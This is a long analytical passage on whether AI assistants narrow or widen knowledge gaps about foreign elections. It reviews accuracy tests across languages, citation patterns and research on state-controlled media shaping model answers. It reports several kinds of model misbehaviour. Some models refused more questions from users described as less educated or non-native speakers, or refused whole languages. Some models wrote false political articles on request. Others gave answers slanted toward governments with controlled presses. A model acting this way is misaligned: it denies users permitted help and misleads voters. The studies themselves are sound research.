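Knowledge may remain unequal even among people who ask assistants about foreign elections. Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap*, proposes that as access spreads, inequality shifts from access to the ability to judge answers. Morisco assumes that educated users are more likely to question an assistant's claims and compare them with other sources, while less educated users are more likely to accept them. Morisco offers no data for this theory. For foreign elections, the ability to check claims may depend more on language than on schooling. Someone who reads Portuguese can quickly check a doubtful claim about a Brazilian candidate in the Brazilian press, but someone who reads only Hindi may find nothing to compare it with.

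The quality of the answers could also widen the gap. Critics fear that the disadvantage of languages with little text reinforces itself. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes how websites in small languages fill up with faulty machine translations, some posted by well-meaning people who can't judge the quality. Developers then collect these pages as training data for the next models. In an interview published by Stanford University (2025), a researcher expects people without AI tools in their own language to fall further behind, including in their ability to take part in advocacy. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* compares misleading answers about civic matters to losing the right to vote. The comparison fits a voter abroad who gets the wrong registration deadline, but it hardly applies to a foreigner who can't vote in the election.

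Assistants might also treat users differently within the same language. Researchers at MIT tested three models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, by putting a short biography of an invented user before each question. MIT News' *Study* reports that all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English, and worst when it described both. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The questions were about science and common misconceptions, and the companies have since replaced all three models, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They show how an assistant that remembers details about its users could serve some of them worse without their noticing.

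Better tools can help everyone and still help those who started ahead the most. *The AI Democratization Paradox* studies the introduction of machine translation to more than 100 language communities on Wikipedia. Editors created substantially more content in many languages, with no loss of quality or readers, but the well-resourced communities gained the most. This matches the pattern that Tichenor and colleagues described, but it concerns people who write articles, and the gains for readers may have been distributed differently.

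### The case that assistants change what kind of gap it is

Matthews concedes that network television gave viewers a "limited and slanted consensus", which complicates the optimistic case. In the mid-1960s, 90% of American television sets in use at the dinner hour were showing one of the three network newscasts. The networks relied heavily on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation in the South.

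Some critics expect assistants to have the same effect across the world. If the teacher and the shopkeeper both got their facts about Brazil from English-language reports, they would also pick up American and British editors' views of which issues matter, and neither would have an obvious reason to suspect it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* offers a theoretical basis for this worry. It treats a language model as a way of connecting people, like a market or a bureaucracy, that links users to the people who wrote the text it learned from. On this view, someone who asks about Brazil is hearing indirectly from people who have written about Brazil, especially those who have written the most. If a country's own journalists publish little online, foreigners could learn about its elections almost entirely through outsiders' descriptions. Kerche and Graham (2026),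 in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, report that ChatGPT favors richer, Western regions when asked questions such as which country is safer. Readers might carry that sort of judgment over to the way a country votes.

The account that dominates an assistant's answers may come from a language other than English. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) distinguish two ways a multilingual assistant can narrow what its users see. In an "information cocoon", it draws on sources in the language of the question, so Arabic speakers get the Arabic press's version and Hindi speakers get the Hindi press's. In "cultural dominance", it finds nothing in the language of the question and falls back on a language with plenty of text, often English. Their experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 found signs of both. They argue that when two countries at war speak different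 languages, an assistant should present both sides, whichever language the user writes in.

These two effects need different remedies. A Russian speaker in a cocoon might see more Kremlin-affiliated reporting, as Google's users did in the studies of Russian-language searches, and might benefit from an assistant that also searched in English. A Hindi speaker who receives only the English-language version might benefit from more reporting from India or directly from Brazil. Developers who tell an assistant to prefer English sources would reduce the first problem and make the second worse.

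Optimists can answer that readers never had a neutral account to lose. News organizations in powerful countries were already deciding which foreign stories reached Delhi, and an Indian paper's report on Brazil may well have come from a Western news agency. An assistant at least lets its user ask what the Brazilian papers say, which most newspapers do not. Where the government controls the press, as in Belarus, an outside account may be the only critical one available. This reply is strongest for people who previously had almost nothing to read about an election, and weaker for those who had a good local press with its own correspondents, since they could lose that perspective.

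### A worked example

A calculation shows how assistants can narrow or widen a gap in knowledge even if their accuracy stays the same. The accuracy rates, 90% and 79%, come from Suzgun and colleagues' test of assistants on BBC news, and the rest of the example is invented.

Suppose people in population A know on average 60% of the important facts about a foreign election and people in population B know 20%, so the gap is 40 points. An assistant answers correctly 90% of the time in A's language and 79% in B's. Users end up knowing exactly what the assistant gets right, and everyone else knows what they knew before. Each population's average is then the share of non-users times their old knowledge, plus the share of users times the assistant's accuracy in its language.

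| | Population A | Population B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the assistant | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 40% of A and 40% of B use it | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72% | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 79 = 43.6% | 28.4 points |
| 40% of A and 5% of B use it | 72% | 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 79 = 22.95% | 49.05 points |

With equal use, the gap falls to about 28 points. B's assistant is less accurate, but B's users had more to learn, so each gains 59 points, compared with 30 for each user in A. If only 5% of B use the assistant, the gap grows to about 49 points, even though both populations know more than before.

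In this example, the number of users matters far more than the difference in accuracy. When 40% of A use the assistant, the gap narrows as long as more than about 20% of B do too. If only 5% of B use it, raising its accuracy in B's language to 90% would narrow the gap by only half a point. If everyone in both countries used it, however, the gap would be 11 points, all of it due to the difference in accuracy. Contrary to the optimists' view, the gap would widen if 40% of each population used an assistant that was right less than half the time in B's language.

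The calculation leaves out that real users forget, misread and skip parts of answers. A user in B who gets wrong answers to 21% of the questions may also now be sure of false claims where they previously had no answer. The example counts only facts and ignores whose account the answers give.

### Where the views part

The view that assistants will narrow the gap is compatible with moderately lower accuracy in small languages, since their speakers often have little other information. It would be hard to defend if accuracy in those languages were much lower, or if answers were worst about the elections that local media cover least.

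The effect of an assistant depends partly on whose sources and whose account its answers use. If the teacher and the shopkeeper both get an answer based on good Brazilian reporting, it is hard to object that the assistant has imposed an outsider's view. That objection is much stronger if both answers rely on the English-language press. If each gets only what their own country's press published, little has changed since people relied on search engines.

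Matthews's argument about convergence requires the balance between parties and candidates to stay mostly the same whatever the language of the question. But a balance can be the same in every language and still be poor. If Gemini's lean toward the AfD appeared in every language, people everywhere would get the same skewed impression of German politics.

Finally, what do people know and believe after asking an assistant? The worked example assumes that users learn everything the assistant gets right, and the German study assumes that they follow its advice. Those who expect wider gaps doubt that the people who know least will ask at all, while those who worry about a single dominant account fear that users will adopt an answer's framing along with its facts. Testing either concern requires experiments on people, because an audit of the answers alone can't show what anyone learned from them.

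## Whether answers are equally accurate in every language and about every country

How assistants affect the gap between the teacher in Ankara and the shopkeeper in Delhi depends partly on how often the assistants' answers are right in Turkish and in Hindi. It also depends on whether their answers are as accurate about Brazil as about better or worse documented countries. Researchers have tested both since 2024, though mostly with questions about general news or about voters' own elections. In several of these tests, the prompt language and the subject country change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a wrong answer.

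### Same-day news in six languages

In the most thorough test, Suzgun and colleagues asked six assistants about same-day BBC news from February 9 to 22, 2026. They used the BBC's English service for the United States and Canada, its French service for Africa, and its Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Local journalists write for each service, so the Hindi articles are not translations of English ones. Each day the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each service and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions per language. Over the two weeks this produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

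A typical question was about a detail that only a reader of the article would know. One Hindi question was about when and where on a road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed. The wrong options were based on common misreadings, such as a number close to the right one or a statement attributed to the wrong person. All six assistants could search the web with their developers' tools. The table shows the percentage of the 350 questions in each language that they answered correctly.

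| | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Grok 4 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 91 | 97 | 96 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 68 | 74 | 55 |
| Average | 91 | 89 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 79 |

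Four of the six assistants answered more than 90% of questions correctly overall, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%. In 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on a similar test in English. Every assistant did worst in Hindi, but scores in the other four languages were within about 2.5 points of those in English, so asking in another language did not generally make answers much less accurate.

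The choice of assistant mattered more than the language. Someone who asked Gemini 3 Flash in Hindi got slightly more right answers than someone who asked GPT-5 in English. The weaker assistants also had larger gaps between languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 8 points lower in Hindi than in its best language, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 20 points lower. People who use an outdated or cheaper assistant may therefore get less accurate answers in general, and especially in their own language.

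Multiple-choice questions overstate assistants' accuracy, since wrong options can be easy to rule out. The assistants answered a single day's questions, from April 6, 2026, both with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22, and the ranking of the assistants stayed the same. In Arabic, GPT-5 lost 32 points, although that figure comes from only 25 questions. Real users don't get a list of options, so the lower scores are probably closer to what they experience, though few people ask about details as fine as the hour of a car crash.

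### Why answers to Hindi questions went wrong

The assistants wrote fluent Hindi and understood the questions, but made mistakes mostly in retrieval. They gave 1,497 wrong answers across all six languages, and three language models voted on the cause of each. In 39% of cases the assistant had failed to find anything useful, and in 33% it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. It had found the right page and misread it in only 3%. These shares are approximate because all three models agreed on just over half of the cases.

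Errors in Hindi often followed the second pattern. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The assistants searched, found English-language shipping sites that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered from those. Assistants from all four companies gave the same wrong answers, which suggests a shared weakness in how search systems process Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that search engines index fewer pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and handle the various spellings of Indian names poorly.

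The test marked an answer of 10–12% wrong only because it differed from the figure in the BBC article. Grok 4 lost a point in English for the same reason. It calculated from each season's figures that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged 4.95 million viewers, while the BBC had written "about six million". Some of the Hindi gap therefore comes from disagreement between sources rather than a lack of knowledge. The same could happen with elections, since newspapers may report different turnout figures depending on when they went to press and whether they counted voters abroad.

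The assistants' citations also leaned toward English-language sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. The leading Indian outlets were Hindustan Times, Aaj Tak and India Today, with 2.1–2.5% each, and only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together supplied 5.4% of citations, more than twice the share of RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet. Nine of the ten most cited sites across all languages publish mainly in English.

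Yet the assistants did almost as well in Russian as in English. Relying on English sources seems to do little harm when the English-language press has covered an event, but a lot when it has not. Many of the Hindi questions that the assistants got wrong were about village incidents, local administration or remarks by people unknown outside India. International agencies report on a Brazilian presidential race in detail, so the shopkeeper in Delhi might get a better answer about that race than about the next council election at home. Press coverage of a vote for governor in a Brazilian state would be closer to that of the village incidents.

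Users can't judge an answer's accuracy by whether it has links. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked third despite citing one in only 85%. Assistants gave the fewest citations in Hindi. Links also don't show which sources an assistant couldn't read. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site and has threatened one with legal action. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, whereas Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the two OpenAI models almost never cited the BBC and had to find the same facts elsewhere.

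Part of the Hindi gap seems to come from the topics BBC Hindi covers. It publishes more local, transport and education news than the other services, and the assistants did worse on those topics in every language. Comparing articles on the same topic made the gap smaller but did not remove it. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, and the same questions sent from Delhi might have brought up more Hindi pages.

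Web search, the most important tool for questions about a current campaign, also helped less in Hindi than in English. It raised GPT-5's score by 31 points in English but by only 15 in Hindi, where the model could already answer about 60% of the questions without it.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

In the BBC test, the language and the region covered changed together, since each service writes for its own audience. A test of American voting questions changed only the prompt language. That test concerns voters' own elections, but someone who asks about American voting rules in Spanish is like a foreigner in that most of the official information is in another language.

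In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six assistants in June 2026 on questions about voting in ten American states. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, on topics such as registering or voting by mail, and five that contained a misleading claim. They asked each assistant all 200 questions in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. An answer to an ordinary question counted as accurate and complete only if a voter could safely act on it, so a correct answer that left out a deadline or a necessary document did not pass.

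By this standard, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. All six assistants did worse in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop, from 89% to 82%. Grok 4.3 dropped 10 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped 14, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each dropped more than 20, with Muse Spark falling to 38%.

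Most of the Spanish answers that failed were incomplete. Omissions and vagueness accounted for about 64% of the loss, and the share of answers that were false or out of date rose from 12% to 18%. One of the largest gaps was on the simple question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state, which 42% of the Spanish answers covered completely, compared with 77% of the English ones. Literal translation caused some of the problems, such as a few answers that confused polling places with county election offices.

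The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones and cited much the same mix of sources. The assistants therefore seem to have had similar pages in both languages but passed on less of their content in Spanish, whereas in Hindi they landed on the wrong page. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the gap probably won't close by itself as models improve, and that developers should check separately whether answers in other languages are complete.

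The difference also shows that a test like the BBC's could have missed incomplete answers. An assistant gets full marks on a multiple-choice question by finding one detail, but if the teacher in Ankara asks what a candidate stands for, a full answer needs several. A Turkish answer could get every fact right and still leave out half of the candidate's program.

The researchers asked each question only once, although assistants can answer the same question differently each time. They typed the questions for Muse Spark by hand because Meta offered no automated access, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. They also picked states partly because their rules had recently changed or were under dispute, so accuracy may be higher for the rest of the country.

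### Earlier tests and answers about the wrong country

Assistants made more basic mistakes in 2024. That year the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration that includes the news organization Proof News, worked with the fact-checkers of Factchequeado to test Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B on 25 questions that a voter in Arizona might ask. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that 43% of the English answers and 52% of the Spanish answers contained false information. Each percentage covers 125 answers, so the difference is about 11 answers, and chance could explain a good part of it.

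Some Spanish answers were about the wrong country. One question asked what it means to be a "federal only voter". In Arizona, this is someone who has not proved their citizenship and may vote only in federal elections. Asked in Spanish, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico. Claude 3 Opus told the user to contact the election authorities of their country or region and gave Mexico and Venezuela as examples. Both models also got the question wrong in English, but those answers were about the United States. The models had used the language of the prompt as a clue to which country the question was about.

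Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Gemini in April 2024, two months before the European Parliament election. The researchers asked ten questions in nine official EU languages and in Turkish, and paired each language with one member state. The answers were worst in Portuguese and Turkish. In Turkish, the chatbots often mixed in information about elections in Turkey, although the questions were explicitly about the European Parliament. Each language had only 40 answers, so the ranking of the other languages means little.

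One of the ten questions concerned people living abroad. An EU citizen living in another member state can generally vote either for candidates in their home country or for those where they live. The chatbots mostly explained only one of these options. Gemini gave a wrong election date once in each of four languages and refused to answer anything in Spanish.

Developers have since replaced all these models. De la Fuente and colleagues describe no answers about the wrong country in their 2026 tests. However, they set the location of every query to an American state, a clue the assistants would not get from a Spanish speaker in Madrid asking about Arizona.

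### Questions that contain a mistake

People who follow an election from far away easily mix up names, dates and parties, and they repeat these mistakes in their questions. Suzgun and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by changing one detail in questions about real news stories. In one article, the Center for Progressive Reform had estimated how much of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had already carried out. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind the plan. The correct answer was a newly added sixth option, that there was not enough information.

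When questions contained a false detail, Grok 4 was right 70% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, hardly better than guessing. The same assistants got 88–96% right when the questions contained no mistake. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude noticed it 78% of the time but then often failed to find the right answer, though even that is more useful to the person asking than a confident answer based on the error. The test used only 100 questions per assistant, all in English, so it can't show whether the drop is larger in Hindi.

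In the American voting test, by contrast, when a question contained a misleading claim about elections, the assistants rejected it in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Most of these claims were well known, such as stories of fraud in past elections, and journalists had debunked them many times. The assistants did worse on vaguer or less famous claims. Five of the six assistants each failed in at least one language to reject a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

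Together, these results suggest that an assistant reliably corrects a false belief about an election only if somebody has already published the correction. Published corrections almost always exist for an American presidential election, but for a parliamentary election in a small country they may exist only in the local language or not at all. In 2024, three of the chatbots that Democracy Reporting International tested explained how to vote by mail in Portugal, where this was not possible.

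### The country asked about

Assistants might also do worse on some countries than on others, whatever the language. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected 440 false claims from fact-checkers in eight parts of the world, translated them into eight languages, and turned them into templates in which they could swap the country or politician. They then asked two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to write articles presenting the claims as true. GPT-4o agreed to write that the Lebanese politician Najib Mikati was profiting from Syrian refugees, but when the researchers put the British prime minister Keir Starmer in the same claim, it answered that there was no verified evidence.

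In a larger run with 195 countries, Llama 3.3 wrote the false article for about 66% of English requests about the United States and Britain and more than 82% of those about Yemen and Eswatini. The rate tended to be higher for countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The relationship is weak, however. The fitted line drops by 8.3 percentage points over the whole scale from 0 to 1, so the least and most developed countries differ by four or five points.

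This experiment measures how willing a model is to write falsehoods on request, not what it knows or what it tells someone who asks in good faith. A second experiment in the same study comes closer to the shopkeeper's situation. The researchers gave a model a mixture of true and false claims, let it read the top five results of a web search, and had it decide which claims were true. The table shows the percentage of claims it judged correctly for some combinations of prompt language and subject country. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

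| Claims from | English | Arabic | Nepali | Turkish | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 73 | 62 | 61 | 66 |
| Arab countries | 52 | 75 | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Nepal | 73 | 61 | 76 | 63 | 49 |
| Pakistan | 66 | 60 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Cameroon | 68 | 67 | 53 | 44 | 48 |

For most places, the model did best in a language spoken there. It judged claims about Pakistan correctly 75% of the time in Urdu but only half the time in Turkish. Claims about the United States were among the easiest in most languages. The results that matter for a foreign election are those where the language and country don't match. In these cases, accuracy was often little better than chance, and it was below chance for claims about Cameroon in Turkish.

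There are exceptions. The model judged claims about Turkey more accurately in Arabic (81%) and Farsi (84%) than in Turkish (67%). The claims also covered health, the economy and other subjects besides politics. The researchers' search setup was simpler than those of commercial assistants, which can run several searches and read more pages. When the model had to check claims, it also became too quick to reject them, including many true ones for which it found no confirmation. In such cases, a user would be told that a correct report about a distant country is doubtful.

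Human experts rated the assistants more favorably. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, reports specialists' ratings of what eight chatbots wrote about sensitive topics in 15 countries. The researchers used the free versions available in 2025 and asked questions in English and in local languages. The specialists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Average accuracy ranged from 3.75 to 4.38. Brazil and Egypt had the highest scores, followed by Canada and Japan, and Mexico, Romania and Colombia were among the lowest.

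Egypt's place near the top shows that accuracy doesn't simply follow wealth or press freedom. Dragomir and colleagues attribute it to decades of international reporting and human-rights work that left a large body of text about the country. They found thinner answers where good material is scattered or mostly local, as with West Papua, an Indonesian region with a long-running conflict over independence. The country scores are hard to compare, though, because the experts rated answers on different topics in each country. The British questions covered the health service and immigration, and one Indonesian question covered a president's attempt to cling to power. The study also doesn't score each language separately.

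Only two of the 30 combinations of country and topic were about elections, those in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Most chatbots correctly described Egypt's elections as tightly controlled and explained the dominance of the president and the army. They were less consistent in explaining how this control works, for example by disqualifying candidates or jailing challengers, and the researchers note that precise vote shares were hard to get. Chatbots also left out specifics in the 2024 tests of the European election. None of the chatbots asked whether the vote would be free and fair mentioned that international observers had found serious flaws in Hungary's elections.

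North Korea is an extreme case, because there are hardly any reliable sources about it in any language. In *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, Cho, Cho and Seo (2025) asked models in March 2024 about seven false rumors and six little-known facts, one of which was that the country holds elections every five years. They repeated each question five times in English, Chinese and Korean. They worded every question as if the statement were true or as hearsay, so a model had to confirm or contradict the user.

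Claude 3 Sonnet was right 75% of the time in English, 72% in Korean and 57% in Chinese. ChatGPT-3.5 scored highest in English, at 57%, and lowest in Korean, at 45%. Google's Gemini refused to answer about 40% of the time in all three languages, which counted against its accuracy. The Chinese model Qwen-72B scored 78% in Chinese, higher than any of the three international models. The South Korean model Solar Mini scored 66% in Korean, below Claude's 72%.

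The models had particular trouble with rumors that newspapers had often printed and seldom corrected, such as the story that Kim Jong Un had his uncle fed to a pack of dogs. Better translation or more searching would not necessarily help, since a search mostly finds the rumor. The test is small and the models are more than two years old, but the problem with the sources remains. It would also affect questions about an election in any country where few reporters can work.

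### Candidates and legislators

The most direct way to compare assistants' knowledge of foreign elections would be to ask them about candidates and members of parliament in many countries and languages. No published test seems to do this. Several studies come close, but each covers only one or two countries, or covers parties rather than people.

Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, found that Meta's Llama Chat had considerable knowledge of national parties' positions in EU politics. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) presents a German-language test of how well models can predict German parties' official answers in the Wahl-O-Mat for the four federal elections from 2013 to 2025. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a large collection of claims extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, including claims about American and German politicians.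 About 75% of the whole collection was true.

The most detailed of these studies, by Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) in *Polistemics*, tested how models use text once a search has found it. In May and June 2026, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages explaining where a party stood on an issue and asked the models to state the party's position. The passages came from the official voting advice applications for the 2025 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. The researchers scored whether each answer reflected the passage accurately, avoided praising or criticizing the party, and was as certain as the evidence allowed.

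On the German election, the models' average score was 97% when the passage was clear. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the passage, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a second passage that contradicted it. Adding irrelevant passages made almost no difference. The models tended to fill gaps in the evidence with what they already associated with a party, and they toned down strong political language. Even a good model therefore gives worse answers when the pages it finds are thin or inconsistent, as they often will be when someone asks about a small foreign party in a third language.

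A proper test would change the prompt language and the subject country separately, as the fact-checking experiment did. Parliaments publish lists of their members, so questions about names, parties and constituencies would be easy to write and mark. Asking in ten languages about 20 legislators from each of 50 countries would take 10,000 questions, fewer than the number of answers in the BBC test. It would still check only simple facts, not whether an answer about a candidate's program is complete.

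### Accuracy and the first two views

In the earlier worked example, where people in both countries used the assistant equally, the gap shrank as long as the assistant's accuracy in the two languages differed by less than 40 points. The average differences in these tests are much smaller, about 10 points for Hindi and 16 for Spanish. Assistants are therefore accurate enough in large languages to narrow the gap if people in both places use them equally.

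People who expect the gap to widen can't base their argument on accuracy in these languages. Their stronger argument is that people who know little about a foreign election won't ask about it, which these tests didn't measure. The tests do give them some evidence about assistant quality, because the weaker assistants served Hindi speakers worst. Even if everyone in both countries used an assistant, the gap could stay wide if one country mostly used good models and the other mostly used old ones.

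The evidence is less encouraging for elections that get little coverage abroad. The fact-checking results suggest that a Turkish speaker may learn plenty about the United States from an assistant but almost nothing reliable about Cameroon. Local news already gives that person little information about Cameroon, so an assistant could do the most good there, but the user may instead go from knowing nothing to believing something false. If commercial assistants perform at all like the simple system in that experiment, they will narrow knowledge gaps about the most famous elections and do little for the rest.

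## Whose sources and whose account reach the answer

An accurate answer can still give one side's account of an election. Governments influence which account an assistant gives by what they publish and what they forbid. Publishers influence it by blocking AI companies from their content, and AI companies influence it by deciding what to collect.

### How a government can shape an assistant it does not own

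A government that controls its press can affect an assistant built in another country without contacting the developer. Its outlets publish a great deal of free text that repeats the same messages in nearly the same words, while its censors block critical articles, so few exist in the country's language. Developers who copy the open web for training data therefore collect the official text but little criticism in that language. When someone asks a question in that language, the model relies more on what it learned in it, so it is more likely to give the official version.

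Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these steps in six studies, most of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

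They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from copies of the web. Two documents counted as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the name, while documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who left out those sites would still collect most of the official text.

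The researchers point out that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. But they found the government's text by searching for copied wording, and Wikipedia's by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the next study looked for traces of it in the models' output. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether it wrote the second half almost word for word. In January 2025, GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. The researchers estimated that the state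 phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that the models were guessing political clichés they had never seen.

None of this shows that the official text changes any answers. To test whether it does, the researchers took Llama 2 13b, a small open model trained on very little Chinese text, and trained it further on Chinese documents. One version got news scripted by the government, another got unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same subjects, and a third got ordinary web pages. All the versions then got the same training in following English instructions. The researchers asked them 144 political questions about China and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

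After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

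This experiment probably overstates the effect in real assistants, because the text a model learns last tends to influence it most, and these versions learned the official articles after almost everything else. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they don't know how closely their training process resembles commercial training.

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the researchers put 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the language of the prompts. The research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, which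 is close to chance, for questions that were not about China.

In a larger test in spring 2024, with language models as judges, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had a wider gap between languages than its smaller one. The gap also appeared in September 2024, when the researchers used 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

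The researchers also asked about other countries, which is closer to asking about a foreign election. Answers to Chinese prompts also tended to be more favorable to Russia and North Korea, in 53.5% to 77.8% of cases depending on the model and country. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Someone in Singapore who asks about Russia's president in Chinese before a Russian election may therefore get a more favorable answer than a neighbor who asks in English.

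### Thirty-seven countries, and newer models

The last of the six studies tested whether the pattern holds beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Turkey, Brazil, Poland and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so one government's media rules affect most of what people write in it. In January and February 2025, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 political questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the national-language answer was more favorable to the people in power than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favorable as the English ones or more critical.

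The researchers say this result is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and no one can randomly assign press freedom to countries. The measure is also relative, so if English-language journalists are especially harsh about a government, a neutral answer in the national language will look favorable next to the English one. The pattern remained when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, which makes this explanation less likely. They concede that each of the six studies, taken alone, could have a more innocent explanation, but argue that media control best explains all six together.

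As a check, they also asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, and the pattern did not appear. Turkish media control therefore seems to affect answers in Turkish about Turkey, but not necessarily answers in Turkish about Brazil. A Turkish citizen in Berlin who consults an assistant in Turkish before voting in a Turkish election is thus more at risk than the teacher in Ankara. A German neighbor who asks about the same election in German may get a more critical answer.

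The paper took about a year and a half to pass review, and by then companies had retired the models it tested. Messing, one of the researchers, therefore led a rerun on 2026 models. Across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. All the newer models still gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

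The rerun covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, a panel of six models did most of the judging, instead of a single model. The researchers also left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result leaves out a third of the questions, perhaps the most sensitive ones. Messing found that the answers DeepSeek V4 Pro did give favored China more than those of any of the other eight models, in both English and Chinese, and comparing languages can't detect a slant that is the same in both.

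Newer models also completed the phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media far more often, though part of the increase may come from a change in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, the researchers instructed the newer models to continue the text without comment but kept the older models' original answers. Larger models usually memorize more, so an increase is unsurprising.

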